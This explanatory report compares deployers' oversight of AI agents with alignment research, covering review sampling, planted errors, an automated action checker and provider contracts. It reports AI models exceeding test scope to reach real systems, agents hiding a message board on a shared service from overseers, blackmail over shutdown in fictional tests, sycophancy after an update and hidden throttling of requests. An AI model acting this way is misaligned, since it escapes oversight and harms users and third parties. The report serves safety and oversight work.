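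Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, and Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may fade once the software is gone. An employee who uses an agent every day and has to work without it during an outage is in the same position as the Polish doctors.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of skill loss among clinicians only in the Polish study, which Budzyń and colleagues have since described as generating a hypothesis. In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest a milder interpretation, that doctors may practise spotting growths less because the software does it reliably, and give more attention to other parts of the examination. They consider this unsafe only if a hospital fails to preserve the skills doctors need when the software is missing or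 wrong. Mitchell and colleagues' claim about skill is therefore plausible, but one disputed study of colonoscopy is weak evidence for a general rule about people who supervise agents.

### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) offers some counter-evidence on attention. New users of Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users who had reached 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. But more experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about ten sessions. A turn is the stretch of work between the user's instruction and the agent's stop. Anthropic concludes that people learn to watch the agent and step in when necessary instead of approving each action.

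Other explanations fit the same figures. Experienced users may set harder tasks, which need more correction. Users also interrupt for many reasons, including to give missing context or corrections (32% of interruptions) and because the agent is slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). If the 32% share holds for experienced users, they give context or corrections mid-task in about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical about the same data, reporting that experienced users "don't intervene much more often".

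None of these figures measures how many errors the users missed. Anthropic also sells the agent, and its data on interruptions come overwhelmingly from software work. The company acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test it before release. In law or medicine, checking an answer may take as much expertise as producing it. Even in software, a test may miss an error like the shifted frames, because the code still runs.

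The data weaken the idea that automatic approval means nobody is paying attention. They also support Anthropic's advice against laws that require a person to approve every action. A firm still needs another way to find out what its employees fail to notice.

### Measures for a deployer, and which ones anyone has tested

Mitchell and colleagues list more than 20 ways to support overseers, some for the companies that build agents and some for those that deploy them. Researchers have tested few of these on people supervising agents, so a deployer that adopts one should measure its effect.

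*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI system that graded students' answers. Participants had 20 minutes to check 82 answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every one, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or the AI's known weaknesses. The researchers recorded how participants experienced the work, but did not test whether more time would have helped them catch more errors.

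If staff don't have time to review everything, as in the earlier example of approving 400 agent actions a day, a firm has to add reviewers, reduce the agent's output or check only some of it. The firm should count review as part of the reviewer's workload. Mitchell and colleagues would also remove productivity targets that reward quick approval.

**Sampling.** A reviewer who examines a random selection of finished tasks has time to check how the agent reached each result. Suppose 2% of an agent's tasks contain a serious shortcut. A sample of 50 has a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of 150 has a 95% chance. At 20 minutes each, 150 reviews take 50 hours, so a firm might spread them over three months. If a reviewer finds no serious shortcuts in 50 tasks, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The statistics are well established, but they apply only if the reviewer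 recognises a shortcut on seeing it.

**Known errors.** To check that assumption, a firm can plant errors in the agent's output, as the hypothetical lender could in its loan files. The laboratory could, for instance, shift one file's labels by a frame. Suppose a reviewer catches 28 of 40 planted errors, or 70%, and finds 35 real ones in the same month. If the real errors are about as hard to spot, there were probably around 50, and the reviewer missed about 15. With only 40 planted errors, the number of real errors could plausibly be from 43 to 64.

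Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and remove any that the reviewer misses before the work goes out. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a reviewer who misses one could take a break, switch tasks or get more training. They also warn that this monitoring is workplace surveillance. If managers use reviewers' scores on planted errors in performance reviews, employees will learn to look for those errors instead of real ones. Planting errors is an old way of testing people and systems, but Mitchell and colleagues offer no trial showing that it keeps people supervising agents alert.

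**Unaided work.** Van de Sande and colleagues propose that doctors regularly practise with the AI switched off, and that hospitals record performance with and without it separately. A firm could do the same by having staff take turns doing a share of the agent's tasks by hand. If a task takes one hour with the agent and four without, doing one task in 20 by hand raises the time for all 20 from 20 hours to 23. In return, the firm would get a regular measure of its employees' own skill. Neither colonoscopy study tested such practice, so the right amount is a guess.

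**Automated first-pass review** is the measure with the clearest test results. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate AI model checks riskier actions before the agent carries them out. The model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't influence its decision. A fast filter flags anything doubtful, and the model then reasons about it more carefully. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, the system hands the decision to a person.

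Anthropic tested the checker on 10,000 ordinary actions by its own employees' agents and on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. The checker wrongly blocked 0.4% of the ordinary actions and missed 17% of the 52 cases. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic says auto mode is much safer than letting an agent act without restrictions but should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

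The checker would probably not have flagged the substitute fly, because it looks for actions that are dangerous or unauthorised, and a bad average is neither. A firm needs separate checks for errors in method, and some are simple to write. One script could compare the number of flies in the analysis with the number in the data. Another could run the agent's code on a test video in which a leg lifts at frame 100, and confirm that the label appears there. These checks stay equally reliable however often they run, but each catches only a mistake that somebody has already thought of.

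When a reviewer finds a new kind of mistake, someone must have the authority to act on it. Passi and Singh advise deployers to specify who can halt an agent, cancel its access, inspect its records and order it to redo the work. They also recommend reporting failures of method as incidents, even if nothing crashed and no data leaked. An employee who found the warehouse shortcut could then have the delivery figures withdrawn and recalculated, and add a check that counts the warehouses.

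## How a deployer's oversight differs from technical alignment research

A company that catches the warehouse shortcut can add a check to protect its own delivery figures, but the agent remains just as likely to take such a shortcut, there and at every other company that uses it. Technical alignment research tries to change that tendency by making an AI model itself pursue what its designers and users intend.

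### What alignment researchers do

Much technical alignment research concerns training. Developers show a model examples of good conduct or reward it for acting well, then check whether it also behaves well in situations that training did not cover. Some researchers test models for deception. Others work on interpretability, which means studying the numbers a model computes internally to work out what drives its behaviour.

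Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) note in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* that public tests already exist for several kinds of failure. These failures include deception, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules).

In a hospital or bank, oversight means watching a system in use and stepping in when it goes wrong. Alignment researchers often use the word for giving a model accurate feedback, so that training rewards good work rather than work that only looks good. Training is harder when people cannot judge the work reliably, as with a long proof or a large program. Researchers call this problem "scalable oversight", and one approach is to have a second AI point out flaws to the human judge.

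| | Deployer's oversight | Technical alignment research |
|---|---|---|
| Object | One system in one workplace, including its staff, settings and permissions | The model itself, in any situation it might meet |
| Tools | Local validation, access limits, approvals, appeals, suspension | Training data and rewards, staged tests, study of internal activity |
| Evidence | What happened to the firm's own patients, customers or applicants | Behaviour in tests, transcripts, internal measurements |
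| Time scale | Seconds to block an action; a year or more to see loan defaults | Hours for a small experiment; months or years for a general method |
| Who can act | The firm's staff and managers | Mostly the provider, and researchers with enough access to the model |

Some deployers can do a little technical alignment work as well as oversight. A firm can retrain a model if its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) are free to download, and some providers let customers train a hosted model further on their own data. But few firms have the staff to tell whether the new training has made the model worse at something else.

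### Why success at one does not guarantee the other

A model can do exactly what its makers intended and still cause harm. Epic's sepsis software could calculate every score as designed, yet a hospital could miss patients by setting the alert threshold too high. A firm can also cause harm by giving a model a bad target. Suppose a phone company tells its AI support agent to close every chat within four minutes. The agent is honest and polite, and it solves most problems in time. But it sends customers with complicated billing errors an accurate link to a help page, and many of them give up.

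A better-aligned model might flag that the four-minute target is too short. But the agent handles one chat at a time and may never have a record of what happened to the customer afterwards. The company can find out by counting how many people write again about the same bill, and it can change the target the same day without retraining the model.

A deployer cannot fix the model through good management. PocketOS could have kept its keys away from the agent that deleted its database, but it could not have retrained the model to follow written rules more reliably.

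The effects of the two kinds of work still combine. If an agent attempts a destructive action once in 10,000 tasks and the firm's controls block 95% of attempts, damage occurs about once in 200,000 tasks. The provider could halve that rate by making attempts half as common, or the firm could halve it by blocking 97.5% of them.

This calculation assumes that the controls are equally likely to stop any attempt. But an agent that looks for a way around an obstacle will tend to find the weak spots, such as a forgotten access key, so the controls may block a much smaller share of real attempts than they did in the firm's own tests.

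### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A provider can change a model's behaviour for a very large number of users at once. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it excessively flattering and led it to endorse harmful statements, according to Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*. Four days later, OpenAI announced in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had withdrawn the update and restored an earlier version.

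OpenAI explained in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), an announcement copied on its community forum, that it had wanted the model's default personality to feel more intuitive. The company trains its models partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it said that this time it had given too much weight to short-term feedback. Mitchell and colleagues warned of a similar risk in training agents on tired users' approvals.

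OpenAI's announcement concerned ChatGPT. Firms that build their own products on OpenAI's models can often choose a dated version, so some of them probably avoided the change. But a firm whose employees used GPT-4o in ChatGPT would have received the new behaviour automatically.

Suppose a consultancy's analysts ask ChatGPT to criticise their draft plans. To check that it still does, the firm runs the same 200 plans with known flaws through the model every morning. The model normally approves 20 of them (10%), but the day after an update it approves 70 (35%). The difference of 25 percentage points is about six times its standard error, so the firm can be confident that something has changed. With only 200 plans, a rise from 10% to 13% could be due to chance.

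The firm would need to test often. The flattering version was in use for only about four days, so a quarterly check would probably have missed it, yet a client might have acted on a bad plan in that time. The firm could not have restored the old version itself. It could only have told its analysts to stop using ChatGPT for this task until OpenAI acted.

OpenAI's central control also had an advantage, because one decision removed the fault for all affected users. The company later concluded that it should test for behaviour and personality problems as it would for any safety risk, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* (2025). Such tests should catch blatant flattery, but they are less likely to reveal that a model now rates one consultancy's plans slightly too highly.

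### What a deployer can ask its provider for

A deployer can reduce surprises by asking for a fixed version, which the provider promises not to change before a stated date. The firm's own test results then stay valid for longer. But the fixed version also keeps its faults, so the contract should specify how the provider will deliver urgent security fixes. The firm also has to plan for the end of support. If the provider supports each version for 12 months and the firm needs two months to test a replacement, testing should start by month ten.

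Notice of changes should also cover the filters and other software around the model. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, describes a policy in an Anthropic system card, the technical document published with a model. Claude would identify requests about developing the most advanced language models and limit its effectiveness on them without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic said it would make these limits visible and admitted, "We made the wrong tradeoff". Few firms develop such models, but a customer affected by a hidden limit could have blamed its own instructions for the worse results and spent days rewriting them.

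Test results are useful only if the buyer knows which version the provider tested, on how many cases, and with which safeguards switched on. For example, in August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute published results from a test in which it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations.

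That is 21% of runs, but a firm that uses Claude to sort invoices should not expect a similar rate. The task called for hacking, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access, and the cyber safeguards that Anthropic applies to its general-release models were off. The figure is much more relevant to a security company that plans to run similar tests.

A deployer can learn from incident reports what to check in its own systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside companies' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A firm that isolates an agent from the internet can check for the same kind of error, for instance by trying to open an outside website from the agent's computer.

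Those cases also show how much a provider's assurance depends on its search. Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. In August, while preparing material for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, it discovered a set of transcripts it had missed, which contained the fourth. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged, and found no other case of similar severity. Anthropic notified everyone affected, but a customer told that there were no other incidents should ask what the provider searched.

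Reports also have to reach somebody who can act on them. *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them* (Singh, 2026) examines how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Weeks earlier, OpenAI's security staff had noticed that the agents were using a shared software service as a message board, and advised that the test could continue. When the agents later disrupted the service, the people leading the response did not know about the message board. They fixed the fault they could see, the test resumed, and the agents set up another board.

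Singh, who co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, concludes that builders and deployers must coordinate so that evidence of a failure reaches people with authority to intervene. OpenAI was both builder and deployer in this case, and its own teams still failed to put the evidence together. When the provider is an outside firm, the evidence must also pass between companies. The deployer should therefore know who at the provider can suspend a feature or reverse an update, and how to reach that person at night.

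A small customer may get none of this, because it has little bargaining power and no general right to test the provider's system, even under the EU's AI Act. It can still choose a provider that publishes such information, or limit what it lets the product do.

### What alignment training has achieved

Alignment researchers made measurable progress in 2026. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied why some earlier Claude models misbehaved in fictional tests. In one test, the model learns that an engineer is about to shut it down and finds evidence of his affair, which it could use to blackmail him. Anthropic had trained its Claude 4 models to behave well almost entirely through ordinary chats. The researchers concluded that this had not taught the models how to behave when they could use other software.

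Researchers tried several ways to reduce misbehavior in Claude Sonnet 4 and measured how often it misbehaved, on average, in tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

| Further training | Amount of text | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Examples of an AI behaving well in similar situations | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
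| More of these reasoned examples | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

The advice examples were the most surprising success because they looked nothing like the tests. In them, the AI only advised a person with a dilemma and took no action itself. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal. Misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's written principles.

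Training the model on situations like the tests reduced misbehaviour on the tests but not in separate automated audits. A provider that trained its model this way could advertise an excellent result while knowing less than before about how the model behaves elsewhere. A buyer should therefore ask whether the provider trained on anything resembling the test it is quoting.

The same research gives firms a reason to test again when they let a chatbot use other software. A model that refuses bad requests in conversation may behave differently once it can send emails or change records. The firm's own tests are especially informative here because the provider has probably never trained the model on them.

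Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they ran most of their experiments on small and mid-sized models, and they do not believe their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Anthropic has used the methods on every model it has released since Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on these tests of misbehaviour. Those models include Opus 4.6, the model behind PocketOS's agent, but a model that never blackmails anyone can still use a delete command carelessly.

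In March, the month before the PocketOS deletion, METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's assessment of Opus 4.6's sabotage risk. METR's confidence rested partly on weeks of public use without a major incident. A cautious firm can apply the same reasoning by waiting a few weeks before it adopts a new model. Common faults will show up in that time, but a failure that affects one customer in 50,000 may not have happened yet, or may not have reached the news.

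Firms can also help providers by describing a fault precisely. Chen and colleagues built AI agents that devised and tested training methods for ten known alignment failures. The best methods reduced the failures, worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers who had up to eight hours each. Providers may soon be able to fix a fault quickly once somebody finds a good way to measure it. The consultancy could send OpenAI 100 of its 200 flawed plans and keep the rest to check whether the fix works on cases OpenAI has not seen.

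### What outside review and interpretability can tell a buyer

In an assessment of its own models published on 14 August 2026, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic judges such harm less likely to come from customers' use than from its own internal use. Internally, it relies on measures much like a deployer's, such as isolating agents, reviewing code changes and blocking some actions.

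In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that part of the assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but they attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

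If a model is safe mainly because it is not yet capable enough to do great harm, a more capable successor may not be safe. A buyer should therefore treat the rating as applying only to the models it covered, up to mid-July, and look for a new rating before upgrading. A low risk of catastrophe also does not mean a low risk of ordinary mistakes, such as a chatbot misstating a refund policy, which would not affect the rating.

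The review was only partly independent. Jurkovic and colleagues call it "relatively lightweight" and based it entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it asked for no deletions and METR changed none of its conclusions, so the published criticism is credible. A buyer still cannot tell how many unfavourable reviews a provider with such a veto might suppress.

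Interpretability may eventually give better evidence, because researchers can use it to look for signs of trouble that do not appear in a model's written output. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that Anthropic's team has moved from trying to understand models completely to safety work that should produce results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

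One reason for Anthropic's change is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 does this much better than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. Written reasoning is still worth checking. Singh reports that OpenAI later tested its current monitoring of written reasoning and found that it would have alerted security staff more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. He adds that this monitoring was not running during the evaluations in which the breach occurred.

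A deployer that uses a model over the internet usually cannot inspect the model's internal activity, so it will depend more on the provider as the model's written reasoning becomes less informative. Anthropic already runs monitors based on interpretability research, but Lindsey's team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. A deployer can ask whether such monitors cover its own agents and whether the provider will tell it when one flags a problem. Whatever the answer, it should keep its own permission controls and backups.

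Lindsey also writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", which sounds less hopeful than *Teaching Claude Why*. The two are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues found methods that carried over to a particular set of tests, while Lindsey describes broader experience with shaping Claude's character. Both are reasons for a buyer to test a model on the work it will do.

### Who should have the final say

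The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that safety is not a property of an AI model, because whether an output does harm often depends on facts the model does not have. A fraudulent email can have the same wording as an honest one, and the danger may be in the web page it links to. Refusing to write persuasive emails would block some fraudsters but also fail honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor would put most defences against misuse outside the model, such as in email filters that can examine the sender and the link.

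Their argument fits much of what goes wrong at deployers. Epic could not learn how many false alarms a particular ward can handle by working on the sepsis model alone. The argument fits agents less well, because an agent that tends to disregard instructions brings that tendency to every firm that uses it. Although context determines how much harm a bad action does, training affects how often the model attempts one. When Kutasov and colleagues changed only the training and kept the situations the same, misbehaviour fell from 22% to about 1%.

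Others want the companies that build the most capable models to have more authority. *Final Authority in AI Governance* (Wang, 2026) sets out their case fairly, although Wang disagrees with part of it. A provider can see during testing that a model has become useful for making biological weapons or attacking computer networks, whereas a bank or hospital has neither the expertise nor the reason to look. Once a dangerous model is widely available, one customer's controls do not restrain another customer, so the decision about whether to release it has to come first. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued that developers should have to test and audit such models, and that release should be blocked or reversed if they are not safe enough.

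Providers also have a commercial interest in releasing their models, and outsiders can see less of what they do than before. Wang cites a transparency index on which major developers' average score fell from 58 to 40 in 2025. He warns of "authority without consequence", in which a provider controls a decision but the customer answers for the result. In an IBM survey he cites, two-thirds of technology chiefs said they were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

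Wang's answer is to divide authority by the kind of decision:

| Decision | Who decides | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to release a powerful model or give it dangerous tools | Provider or another upstream authority | It sees evidence of dangerous abilities first |
| Whether a particular action may go ahead in a firm | Deployer | It knows the circumstances and bears the consequences |
| Whether to proceed when both kinds of risk are serious | Both, at their own levels | Neither has all the relevant information |

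An electricity company might want an agent to look for security holes in its control systems. The model's provider would decide whether the company may use a model with strong hacking skills. The company would decide whether the agent may touch live equipment, and when. On the most natural reading of Wang's proposal, both would have to approve the test.

To make the deployer's authority workable, Wang favours a system called Proof-Carrying Agent Actions. It attaches a record to each important action, showing which rules applied, who approved it and what happened. The record belongs to the deployer and stays readable if the firm changes providers. That would help a firm whose agents come from several companies, but even a complete record does not show that the approver understood the request.

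Wang acknowledges that his closeness to this system may have biased him towards deployers. He compares the two models of authority on six criteria that he chose himself, and he rates deployers higher on all but one, the ability to see dangerous capabilities early. Two of the criteria, a lasting record and the ability to move between suppliers' software, are strengths of the system he favours. His division of authority is still persuasive because it depends on what each side can know, not on the ratings.

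Wang's proposal doesn't cover when to accept an ordinary update, a decision deployers face more often than the release of a dangerous model. The GPT-4o update, for example, gave nobody a dangerous new tool and was not an action by any one firm. A sensible extension would let the provider decide what to offer and the deployer decide when to switch, within a fixed support period. The provider could still impose an urgent safety fix but would have to announce it. The consultancy could then test the new version on its 200 flawed plans while its analysts kept using the old one.
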